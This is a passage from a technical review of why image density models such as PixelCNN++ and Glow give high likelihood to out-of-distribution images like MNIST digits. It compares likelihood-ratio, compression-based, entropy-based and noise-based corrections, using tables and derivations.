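The table gives the mean AUROC on MNIST over ten training runs for the ratio and some of the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

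| Score | Needs clothing labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | No | 0.089 |
| Likelihood ratio, $\mu$ tuned | No | 0.973 |
| Likelihood ratio, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ tuned | No | 0.994 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.942 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | Yes | 0.857 |
| Highest class probability of one classifier | Yes | 0.734 |
| Classifier of clean against noisy clothes | No | 0.455 |

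With both settings tuned, the likelihood ratio misranks about 6 in every 1,000 garment–digit pairs, compared with 911 for plain likelihood.

The often-quoted AUROC improvement from 0.091 to 0.996 comes from a single run. Ren and colleagues write that the L2 penalty raises the AUROC from 0.973 to 0.996, which compares a ten-run mean with one run. The ten-run mean with the penalty is 0.994.

The penalty also makes the results more consistent. Ren and colleagues report variation between runs of 0.031 without it and 0.001 with it. They call these figures standard errors, but the first is more likely a standard deviation. AUROC can't exceed 1, so ten values with a mean of 0.973 can't have a standard error above 0.027.

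The Mahalanobis method was the strongest competitor. It uses a classifier trained on the ten types of clothing, fits a Gaussian distribution to the classifier's last-layer activations for each type, and measures how far a new image is from the nearest Gaussian. It misranks about 58 pairs in 1,000. The ratio does better and needs no labels, although choosing its settings takes some help, as described below.

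Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to tell clean clothing images from noisy ones and used its log-odds as the score. The classifier scored 0.455, as the last row of the table shows, while the density models scored 0.994. This is the most puzzling result in the table because, in theory, a perfect classifier of this kind computes the same ratio as two perfect density models. Its log-odds equal the logarithm of the clean probability over the noisy probability, up to a constant. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this identity to estimate a ratio directly, with stand-in outliers in place of noisy images.

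The noise rates differed, since Ren and colleagues tried rates only up to 0.1 for the classifier. They suggest that features that help detect noise may not help detect other outliers. That seems plausible, because a digit is no noisier than a garment. If so, the ratio's success depends more on how density models behave on images unlike their training data than on the ratio as a mathematical quantity.

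### Why the background can't cancel exactly

The noise limits how well the background model can predict black. At $\mu = 0.3$, a pixel that was black in the original image is still black in the noisy copy with probability 0.7 + 0.3/256, or about 0.70. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, can therefore give black a probability of at most about 0.70, which is a negative log-probability of 0.51 bits. The main model has no such limit, and its negative log-probability for a black pixel in an empty area can be almost zero. Each black pixel therefore adds about half a bit to the log ratio.

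Trained networks will deviate from this calculation. PixelCNN++ should be able to come close to it, even with a single logistic curve per pixel. A curve centered at −80 with a scale of 100 gives black a probability of 0.69 and spreads the rest over the brighter values. The greater uncertainty comes from training the background model on noisy images. At $\mu = 0.3$, noise alters practically every training image, so the clean images the model has to score are all unlike the ones it was trained on.

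The leftover half a bit per black pixel totals about 325 bits for a digit, which has about 635 black pixels, and about 201 bits for a garment, which has about 392. This 124-bit difference wrongly favors the digit.

The ratio can still work because object pixels leave something behind too. Suppose the background model guesses the original value of each pixel as well as the main model does, and differs only in allowing for noise. If the main model gives a pixel's actual value the probability $p$, the background model gives it $0.7p + 0.3/256$. That pixel then adds

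$$-\log_2\!\left(0.7 + \frac{0.3}{256\,p}\right)$$

bits to the ratio. The table shows what this means for different pixels. The first two bit counts are rough estimates for Ren and colleagues' clothing model, and the last comes from an invented example.

| Pixel | Bits under the main model | Contribution to the ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Black background | 0.1 | +0.51 |
| Average clothing pixel | 5.7 | +0.39 |
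| Value predicted no better than by uniform guessing | 8 | 0 |
| Surprising value | 12 | −2.5 |
| Bright stroke where black was nearly certain | 26 | −16.3 |

A black pixel adds 5.6 bits more to an image's score than an average clothing pixel under plain likelihood, but only 0.12 bits more under the ratio. A digit's 243 extra black pixels therefore give it an advantage of about 1,370 bits before the correction and about 29 bits afterwards. The correction only needs a black pixel and a reasonably well-predicted clothing pixel to contribute nearly the same amount, so the background doesn't have to cancel exactly.

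After the subtraction, badly predicted pixels affect the score most. A pixel can add at most 0.51 bits, but it can subtract any amount once the main model gives it a probability below 1/256. The background model's probability never falls far below that level because the model allows for random values at every pixel, whereas the main model can give the actual value a probability close to zero. On these figures, about 20 pixels of the kind in the last row would cancel a digit's entire gain from its black pixels. This fits Ren and colleagues' observation that the ratios of the digits lie close to 0 and those of the clothes are mostly positive.

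Their heat maps suggest that the models differ in more than noise. If noise were the only difference, black pixels would contribute most to the ratio, but the maps show the ratio concentrated on the object. The background model must therefore also be worse than the main model at predicting fabric, as the original derivation assumes.

An ideal background model, one that exactly matched a noisy version of the main model's distribution, could gain only a little from this. The noise leaves an image unaltered with probability $0.70^{784}$, so the ideal model's likelihood can't be more than about 402 bits below the main model's. That averages 0.51 bits per pixel, which the black pixels already account for. If the object stands out on the heat maps, the real background model probably predicts fabric worse than an ideal one would. This might also be why the L2 penalty helps, although Ren and colleagues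 didn't test that.

The total score hides these opposing contributions. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes the related criticism that likelihood ratios and several other corrections reduce everything a model has computed to one or a few numbers.

### Choosing the settings

A lower perturbation rate leaves less of the background's contribution in the ratio. By the same calculation, a black pixel contributes 0.32 bits at $\mu = 0.2$ and 0.15 bits at $\mu = 0.1$. But a lower rate also makes the two models more alike. At $\mu = 0$, without a penalty, they would be identical and the ratio would be zero for every image, so the best rate has to be found by experiment.

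Ren and colleagues tried three values of $\mu$ and three of $\lambda$, and chose among them using the printed letters of notMNIST as outliers rather than the digits from the final test. They also tried tuning without real outliers, using clothing images with 2% of the pixels randomized. The table gives the validation AUROC for each combination.

| $\lambda$ | notMNIST, $\mu$ = 0.1 | notMNIST, $\mu$ = 0.2 | notMNIST, $\mu$ = 0.3 | Simulated, $\mu$ = 0.1 | Simulated, $\mu$ = 0.2 | Simulated, $\mu$ = 0.3 |
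|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

On the letters, six of the nine combinations did worse than guessing. The best one, $\mu = 0.3$ with $\lambda = 100$, reached only 0.798 on the letters but 0.996 on the digits in the same run. Ren and colleagues tried no higher values of $\mu$ or $\lambda$, so stronger noise or a stronger penalty might have worked better. The ratio's near-perfect result on digits doesn't extend to every kind of outlier, even among small grayscale images of characters.

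The simulated outliers led to a different choice, $\mu = 0.1$ with $\lambda = 100$. That combination scored 0.958 on the digits but 0.414 on the letters, so tuning on letters alone would have ruled it out.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the settings are easy to tune. The result of 0.958 partly supports this, since it required no real outliers and still beat the Mahalanobis method. But the table shows that a setting's performance on one kind of outlier is a poor guide to its performance on another, and in practice nobody knows which kind will appear.

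The result also depends on how the model is trained. When Ren and colleagues rescaled the pixel values from 0–255 to between −1 and 1 before feeding them to the network, the AUROC on digits was 0.936, slightly below that of the Mahalanobis method. They suggest that the unscaled version learns a better background model because of how the network is initialized. However, they also trained the rescaled version for 600,000 steps instead of 50,000, so the drop may not come from rescaling alone.

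### Later attempts with other models

In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.75 on digits with a simpler PixelCNN++. However, they set $\mu$ to 0.1, while Ren and colleagues had usually found that 0.3 worked best.

The ratio has also had mixed results with VAEs. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, trained a main and a background VAE on Fashion-MNIST, with $\mu = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 10$. On digits the ratio worked fairly well, raising the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.924. But it lowered the AUROC for some outliers that plain likelihood had already caught, from 0.999 to 0.785 on house numbers from SVHN and from 0.928 to 0.775 on images of a single random gray level. With VAEs trained on color photographs, the ratio failed badly on house numbers.

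Xiao, Yan and Amit attribute these failures to the design of VAEs. The ratio depends on a difference in how well the two models predict individual pixels, and a VAE's short code smooths out the background and reduces that difference.

The ratio may work poorly on single-color images. If the main model predicts every pixel of a black image almost perfectly, each pixel adds about half a bit to the ratio at $\mu = 0.3$. The image would get close to the highest ratio an ideal background model allows, so the detector would accept it as clothing.

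More recent papers seem to discuss the method more often than they retest it on clothes and digits. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found that background pixels also strongly influence the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. It concludes that separating house numbers from photographs better would require reducing that influence, as Ren and colleagues proposed.

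### Background models trained on general images

A background model can also learn from a broad set of images instead of noisy copies of the training data. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained one on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small photographs. They trained the main model, which has the same architecture, on the in-distribution images. The score is again the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods.

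They argue that convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, learn much the same local regularities from any image dataset, and that these regularities dominate the likelihood. They found that a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST and one trained on MNIST rank images similarly by likelihood, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The part of the likelihood that the two models share can't help tell clothes from digits, so it makes sense to subtract it.

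They also tested whether the architecture contributes to the problem by replacing the convolutional layers in Glow with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. This model was much worse at predicting clothes, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but much better at detecting digits as outliers, with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.15. This is good evidence that the high likelihood of digits comes largely from local prediction.

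Unlike a noise-trained model, a general-image model has no training data that leads it to assign extra probability to random values in the middle of an empty area, so the half-bit limit doesn't apply. It can also serve as the background model for many different main models, whereas Ren and colleagues' method requires a new background model for each training set. The difficulty is then finding a suitable collection of general images rather than choosing the right noise.

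Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the approach on nine pairs of color-image datasets. The average AUROC rose from 0.613 with plain likelihood to 0.857 with the ratio for Glow, and from 0.632 to 0.870 for PixelCNN++. Replacing the background model with a file compressor gave a smaller improvement. These tests didn't apply the ratio to clothes and digits, so they don't show how well a general background model would correct that case.

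The two models need to match. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired a Glow main model with a PixelCNN++ background model, the average AUROC fell to 0.532, lower than with no correction. PixelCNN++ predicts photographs much better than Glow does, but its lead on house numbers is smaller, so the subtraction penalized the photographs more than the outliers. The derivation's first assumption failed here because the two models didn't predict the shared part equally well.

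The choice of general images used to train the background model also matters. In a test on brain scans, one type of MRI image was in-distribution and three other types were outliers. The AUROC was 0.533 with plain likelihood, 0.683 with a background model trained on Tiny Images, and 0.783 with one trained on all four types of scan. The most specific background model did best, but its training data included the outlier types, which can't be counted on in practice.

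Even with a good general background model, the ratio depends on more than what an image shows. Schirrmeister and colleagues searched 120,000 Tiny Images for those with the highest ratios under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Some showed birds and planes, which appear in CIFAR-10, but most were simple images and many were mainly blue. The ratio improved on plain likelihood, which had ranked single-color squares highest, but it was still sensitive to overall color.

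### The implementation in Alibi Detect

Alibi Detect, an open-source Python library from the company Seldon, includes a version of Ren and colleagues' method. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.od.llr*, the default perturbation rate is 0.2, and the background model has the same architecture as the main model unless the user supplies a different background model. The library reverses the sign of the ratio so that higher scores indicate stronger outliers, and it can score individual pixels as well as the whole image.

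A worked example in Alibi Detect's documentation, *Likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection with PixelCNN++*, applies the method to clothes and digits with $\mu = 0.2$ and no L2 penalty. It correctly classifies 90.1% of 20,000 test images, half clothes and half digits. Accuracy at one threshold isn't directly comparable with an AUROC, but if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, 90.1% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, close to Ren and colleagues' average without the penalty.

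The example sets its threshold at the median score of a batch of 500 images, half of them digits. This requires knowing the proportion of outliers in advance, which is rarely possible in practice. It would be more realistic to score clean clothing images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, the library's default, which accepts 5% false alarms. The documentation gives no accuracy for that approach.

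The example also plots each pixel's log-likelihood under both models and describes the background as canceling out in the ratio. At $\mu = 0.2$, a calibrated background model would leave about 0.32 bits per black pixel in the log ratio. That is hard to see in a plot where object pixels differ by several bits, but it adds up to about 200 bits over the 635 black pixels of an average digit.

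## Is the cause the background, or the simplicity of the whole image?

An image that is four-fifths blank is also simple. Serrà and colleagues argue that density models give high likelihoods to simple images of every kind, and that a blank background is only one of the things that can make an image simple. If they are right, smooth shading, low contrast and plain shapes would also raise the likelihood, even in photographs with no blank background.

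Comparing only digits and clothes can't show which is the cause, because the digit images have more background and are also simpler overall. A correction that discounts blank pixels would be enough if the background were the cause, but not if any predictable texture had the same effect.

### Compressed length as a measure of simplicity

The length of the shortest program that outputs an image would be an ideal measure of its complexity, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. A lossless file compressor gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues therefore define the complexity of an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values as

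$$L(x) = \frac{|C(x)|}{d},$$

where $|C(x)|$ is the number of bits in the compressed file, without its header. This gives complexity in bits per dimension, the same unit as the negative log-likelihood. They tried three compressors: PNG, JPEG2000 and the more recent FLIF.

They then measured how closely compressed length tracks likelihood across their datasets, which include handwriting, clothes, photographs, single-color squares and random noise.

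| Model | Trained on | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| PixelCNN++ | Fashion-MNIST | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | −0.94 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with compressed length accounts for 81% to 92% of the variation in likelihood under the photograph models, but only 56% to 61% under the clothing models. Both ranges are probably too high, because single-color squares and random noise lie at the extremes of both measures and strengthen the correlations.

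Compressed length also detects outliers about as badly as likelihood does. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROC on SVHN house numbers was 0.083 for the likelihood of either model and 0.077 for compressed length, which involves no training. The two match less closely on other datasets, such as traffic signs, where Glow's likelihood reached 0.609 and compressed length 0.356. The likelihood therefore contains some information about the training data that compressed length lacks.

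The pattern also appears within a single dataset. According to *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026), many independently trained models give their highest densities to the CIFAR-10 test images with smoother backgrounds, larger uniform regions and less fine detail. These are often the same images across autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models. Differences between datasets therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but the result doesn't show whether the cause is the background or the simplicity of the whole image, because smooth backgrounds and a lack of detail occur together.

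### Coarser noise also has less contrast

To isolate the effect of complexity, Serrà and colleagues coarsened noise images into uniform blocks and found that larger blocks brought higher likelihoods. A 32-by-32 color image of pure noise has 3,072 independent values. Averaging over blocks 2 pixels wide leaves 768, and widths of 4, 8, 16 and 32 leave 192, 48, 12 and 3. They reason that the images differ only in block size, so complexity must have a major influence on likelihood.

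But averaging also reduces contrast. Values drawn uniformly between 0 and 255 have a standard deviation of about 74 gray levels. The average of a block $k$ pixels wide has a standard deviation of about $74/k$, which is 37 for blocks of 2 and 2.3 for blocks of 32. The coarsest images are therefore close to mid-gray, so the rise in likelihood could come from the larger blocks, the lower contrast or both.

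Contrast is a serious candidate, because Nalisnick and colleagues had already proposed a mathematical explanation based on it.

### Data with less variance

Nalisnick and colleagues asked when a second dataset $q$ will get a higher average log-likelihood than the training data $p^*$. They approximated the model's log-density around a point $x_0$ by its slope and curvature there. If both datasets have $x_0$ as their mean, the slope terms cancel and the difference is

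$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and $\nabla^2$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Where the log-density curves downwards, as it does near a peak, images lose likelihood as they move away from the mean, and the dataset that stays closer to it scores higher.

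To see the size of the effect, suppose the model's density for a single pixel value is a Gaussian centered at 128 with a standard deviation of 20. For data with the same center and spread, the log-density is on average 0.72 bits below its peak. For data with the same center but a standard deviation of 10, it is only 0.18 bits below. Over the 3,072 values of a small color image, that difference of 0.54 bits per value makes the log-likelihood of the less varied data about 1,660 bits higher.

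The general formula contains curvatures that are hard to calculate for a real network. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image. For this model, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, the difference reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right].$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each color channel, summed over all positions. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian to which the flow maps images. Every $\alpha$ is squared, so the expression can't be negative whatever the weights are, and training the same model differently should not help. That fits their observations that the gap in ordinary Glow persisted throughout training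 and stayed almost unchanged when they averaged five separately trained models.

They also tested the idea by moving the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards 128, which reduces the variance without altering what the images show. This raised the likelihood of both datasets.

Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near the mean image, which real images rarely resemble. They checked the equal-means assumption for the color pair, where the averages at any one position differed by less than 38 gray levels, but they didn't do the calculation for digits and clothes. A typical garment covers much more of the frame than a typical digit, so the two mean images probably differ and the slope term may not cancel.

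Two of Serrà and colleagues' synthetic datasets provide a sharper test. In one, every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 255. In the other, each image is a single random color, drawn from the same range. Every pixel value therefore has the same mean and variance in both datasets, so a formula that uses only those variances predicts the same score for both. Yet PixelCNN++ scored the noise at 8.22 bits per dimension and the single colors at 0.25.

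The datasets differ in how pixels vary together, and Nalisnick and colleagues dropped that information when they treated the covariance matrices as diagonal. The comparison shows that low variance at each pixel can't be the general explanation, though it doesn't refute their result for the flow they analyzed, because it uses PixelCNN++ instead. It also removes much of the doubt about the coarsened noise, since images of a single random color score well without any loss of variance.

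### Splitting the likelihood into entropy and divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the identity that justifies maximum-likelihood training and apply it to the outliers. If the outliers come from a distribution $Q$, their average log-likelihood under the model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) - H(Q).$$

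The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how badly the model fits $Q$. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the outliers are and does not depend on the model. An outlier dataset that the model fits badly can still score well if its entropy is low enough.

Suppose the training data consist of 16 equally common images, and the outliers are 2 other images, also equally common. The training data have an entropy of 4 bits and the outliers 1 bit. A model gives each training image a probability of 1/20 and each outlier 1/10, so the 18 probabilities add up to one.

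| | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Average negative log-likelihood (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4 | 0.32 | 4.32 |
| Outliers | 1 | 2.32 | 3.32 |

The model fits the training images much better than the outliers, with a divergence of 0.32 bits instead of 2.32. The outliers still get the higher likelihood because their entropy is 3 bits lower.

Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow scores give a rough version of this table for real images. New digits average 989 bits under the model trained on digits, so the entropy of MNIST can't be much more than that. They average 1,437 bits under the clothing model, so the divergence is at least 448. New clothes average 2,319 bits under that model. If both models fitted their own data perfectly, the digits would gain 1,330 bits from their lower entropy and lose 448 from their worse fit to the clothing model, which gives the observed advantage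 of 882 bits. Neither model is perfect, so the true entropies are somewhat lower, but the clothing model would have to be very poor for the entropy difference to disappear.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments. They wanted to compare the two terms but noted that entropy is hard to estimate for data with so many dimensions. For Serrà and colleagues' synthetic datasets, however, entropy can be calculated from how the images were made. Uniform noise has 8 bits of entropy per value, or 24,576 per image. A random single color has 24 bits per image. Subtracting these from PixelCNN++'s average scores leaves a divergence of roughly 680 bits for the noise and 740 for the single colors. The model fits the two datasets about equally badly, so nearly all of the difference in likelihood, some 24,500 bits per image, comes from entropy.

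A higher average score for outliers doesn't guarantee that most outliers score higher than most training images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an outlier scores higher. If the score difference between a random outlier and a random training image has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the outlier scores higher with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. For a mean of 882 bits and a standard deviation of 250 bits, this probability is at least about 92%.

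The identity holds whatever mechanism produces the scores, so it can't show whether the background or the simplicity of the whole image is the cause. Pixels that are black in nearly every digit add almost nothing to MNIST's entropy, so the background is one source of its low entropy. Entropy also describes a whole dataset, so it doesn't measure how simple each image is. A dataset that repeated one detailed photograph 10,000 times would have zero entropy, but encoding each copy with a model trained on other photographs would still take thousands of bits, all of which would count as divergence.

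Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out a limit of their argument. If a model matched its training data perfectly and the outliers never overlapped with those data, the divergence would be infinite and the model would assign the outliers zero likelihood. Real models don't behave this way, which suggests that imperfect fit is part of the problem.

### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues turned their explanation into a detector by subtracting an image's complexity from its negative log-likelihood:

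$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x \mid M) - L(x).$$

A higher $S$ means a more outlying image. The score has the same form as Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio with the sign reversed, because a compressor is itself a kind of density model. A code that can always be decoded can't give short codewords to every image, in the same way that probabilities can't all be large. A compressed file of $|C(x)|$ bits therefore corresponds to a probability of $2^{-|C(x)|}$ under a universal model $M_0$, which suits images in general and no dataset in particular. Substituting this gives

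$$S(x) = \frac{1}{d}\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid M_0)}{p(x \mid M)}.$$

If both models are equally plausible beforehand, a positive $S$ means the image more probably came from the universal model than from the trained one. A simple outlier takes few bits under both, so its high likelihood no longer makes it look like an inlier. A complex outlier takes many bits under both, but the compressor should need fewer than a model trained on other data. The method needs no second network, and its only setting is the choice of compressor.

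That choice matters a great deal for digits. The table shows the AUROC of $S$ for models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST.

| Compressor | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| FLIF | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| PNG | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.493 | 0.687 |

With Glow, the same formula is nearly perfect using one compressor and no better than guessing using another. For the other outliers that Serrà and colleagues tested on the clothing models, including Omniglot's handwritten characters, every compressor gave at least 0.997.

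The entropy identity helps to explain this. Averaging $S$ over a dataset cancels the entropy and leaves two divergences, one from the trained model and one from the compressor. The score therefore works only if the compressor suits the outliers about as well as it suits the training data. In Nalisnick and colleagues' figures, digits score 1.125 bits per dimension better than clothes, so $S$ ranks them correctly on average only if the compressor saves more than 1.125 bits per dimension on digits relative to clothes. (Serrà and colleagues trained their own models on resized images, so their threshold will differ.) JPEG2000 may fall short because it builds images from wavelets, which suit smooth photographs better than thin bright strokes on black. Serrà and colleagues left the exceptional cases for later work.

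One can choose a compressor without seeing any outliers by taking whichever produces the smallest files. Serrà and colleagues tried a version of $S$ that uses the shortest result for each image and found little difference from using FLIF alone, since FLIF's result was almost always the shortest. The FLIF column is therefore the fairest summary of the method. It may still slightly overstate how well the method works, because they compared outliers with the model's training images. By the same procedure, Glow with FLIF separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618, when ideally it would have been 0.5.

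Single-color images are a problem for the simplicity explanation. They all compress to almost nothing, and practically every one of them compressed to a shorter length than every CIFAR-10 photograph. Yet in about 2% of comparisons, Serrà and colleagues' Glow model gave the single-color image a lower likelihood than the photograph, which compressed length can't explain. This doesn't undermine $S$ as a detector, because an unusually low likelihood only raises a single-color image's outlier score.

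Subtraction can also overcorrect. In the formula, each extra bit of compressed length offsets exactly one bit of negative log-likelihood. If complexity has a weaker effect than that on a particular model, $S$ will favor complex images instead of simple ones. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide found such a case with Glow and JPEG2000 in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024). With house numbers as the training data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers, $S$ had an AUROC of only 0.081, although plain likelihood usually handles this direction well.

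*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) tests whether an image generator has memorized particular training images. Its score showed the same bias towards simple images, so the paper divides the score by the image's compressed length raised to a power $\beta$. This avoids the one-for-one assumption because $\beta$ sets how strongly complexity counts.

### Why would a flow favor simple images?

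Osada and colleagues propose that a flow maps a simple image $x$ to a point $z$ closer to the center of the flow's Gaussian, where the density is highest.

Their argument considers a small ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $z$. Let $P$ be the probability inside the ball, $L_A$ a limit on how much the flow stretches distances nearby, and $C(x)$ the compressed length per dimension. They arrive at the inequality

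$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{L_A^2}\,(1 - P) \le c\, e^{C(x)},$$

where $c$ is a constant. For a simple image the right side is small, so the left side must be small as well. Either $P$ is large, which puts $z$ in a dense region, or $L_A$ is large, which allows more stretching. Both would raise the likelihood.

Osada and colleagues base the inequality partly on a measurement. They picked random points near an image's position $z$, converted them back into images, and found that the results differed more from the original when the original was complex. They present the inequality as a hypothesis. It only sets a limit, so it allows simple images to score well but doesn't prove that they must.

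The experiments are stronger than the derivation. Osada and colleagues tested five kinds of flow, all trained on CIFAR-10, on two sets of images with controlled complexity. The first set was Serrà and colleagues' coarsened noise. For the second, they made 1,024 CIFAR-10 test photographs simpler by averaging over blocks or more complex by adding small patches of weak noise. In all ten combinations of flow and image set, simpler images landed closer to the center. In the three flows whose stretching can vary between images, the stretching term also rose as images became simpler.

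The altered photographs help separate the effect of the background from that of simplicity, because they have no blank background and the changes kept the same scene but made it more or less detailed. The likelihood still varied with the complexity of the image.

Osada and colleagues then replaced Serrà and colleagues' subtraction with a detector that learns the joint distribution of the two quantities. They plotted each training image by its compressed length and its density at $z$, fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the points, and flagged new images that fell far from them. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 0.915 on house numbers and 0.832 on celebrity faces, compared with 0.941 and 0.528 for $S$ with JPEG2000.

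Their result for digits is uncertain. For a clothing model, the paper gives AUROCs on digits of 0.986 for the new detector with Glow and 0.525 for $S$. But in every row, the table has the same figures for MNIST and for notMNIST's printed letters, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The digits column is more likely to be the copy, because it gives an AUROC of 0.976 for one of the flows, while the paper's precision–recall score for the same flow and digits is 0.517, about what guessing would produce.

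### Adding noise to raise the entropy

If low entropy gives outliers their advantage, making them noisier should remove it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, first tried this on outliers alone. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 or on celebrity faces, and added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers before scoring them. The AUROC rose steadily as they added more noise, and approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise of that size is less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels and would be hard to see.

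A detector doesn't know in advance which images are outliers, so Kim and Yoon vary the noise according to how familiar an image looks:

1. Pass the training images through ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and store the resulting features.
2. For a new image, find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its features and the stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4(1 - \lambda)$ to the image.
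4. Score the noisy image with the flow, and flag it if the likelihood is low.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of about 5 gray levels, and one with a similarity of 0.75 gets about 26. Kim and Yoon back the method with lower bounds on the likelihood gap. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added only to outliers from $Q$, the training data $P$ lead on average by at least

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - D_{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

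This grows with $\sigma$, so enough noise will always restore the right order on average. The next table gives AUROCs for Glow and another flow, ResFlow, trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST.

| Score | ResFlow | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.880 | 0.736 |
| $S$ with PNG | 0.881 | 0.860 |
| Osada and colleagues' detector, with PNG | 0.849 | 0.796 |
| Likelihood ratio with a noise-trained background model | 0.972 | 0.962 |
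| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Noise alone, without the image | 0.944 | 0.942 |

The first row is surprising because plain likelihood ranked most pairs correctly, unlike in earlier results. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied them into three color channels, but they don't explain the difference. Because there was no reversal to repair, their figures for this pair of datasets are weak evidence of how the method copes with a full reversal. The method did repair one on color images, raising the AUROC on house numbers from 0.026 to 0.992 with ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10.

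In the last row, the flow scores pure noise instead of the test image, and the strength of the noise depends on the similarity $\lambda$. Kim and Yoon take the good results as a sign that likelihood depends more on entropy than on content. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a flow gives lower likelihoods to stronger noise. The information about which images are outliers comes entirely from ResNet-152. Using $\lambda$ as the score, without any flow, gave 0.945 on digits, and Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat that. Their ResFlow result on digits ranged from 0.862 to 0.964, depending on the classifier.

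To check whether the flow contributes anything, they replaced $\lambda$ with only moderately informative random values. With house numbers as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the random values alone gave 0.759, and the full method gave 0.816. The flow does help when the similarity is weak, at least for this choice of training data and outliers, where plain likelihood already works.

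### Where the two explanations disagree

Simplicity explains several results that the background explanation, taken narrowly, does not. The narrow explanation covers only black areas that were also often black in the training images, so it gives no reason to expect high scores for a mid-gray square, blocky noise or a blurred photograph, all of which score well. It also does not explain why models trained on photographs score digits higher than clothes, as Serrà and colleagues found.

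The effect also appears in data that aren't images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) trained a density model on electroencephalograms, which are recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Smoothing the signals raised their likelihood, even though a smoothed signal has no blank part, and the most heavily smoothed ones scored highest. Recordings with completely flat channels, which resemble a blank background, also scored high.

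The single-color images are evidence against simplicity as the only cause. If only compressibility mattered, none of them should score worse than a photograph, but a few do. This suggests that familiarity with the particular color also matters, as familiarity with black does in the background explanation for pictures of clothes. The weaker correlations for clothing models are consistent with this. Compressed length leaves about 40% of the variation in their likelihoods unexplained, and familiarity with black may account for some of it, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

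The evidence fits best if "simple" means easy for this particular model to predict from neighboring pixels. The black background is then the most important example in digit images. A general-purpose compressor only approximates how easily the model can predict an image, which would also explain why the correction depends on the choice of compressor.

Two changes to a clothing image would test this more directly while keeping the number of black pixels the same. Painting the garment a flat gray would make the image simpler. Shuffling all the pixels would break up the blank areas and make the image much harder to compress. If the likelihood depends on the number of black pixels, neither change should affect it much. If it depends on predictability, painting should raise it and shuffling should lower it sharply.

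## How much of the bias comes from the formula that scores each pixel?

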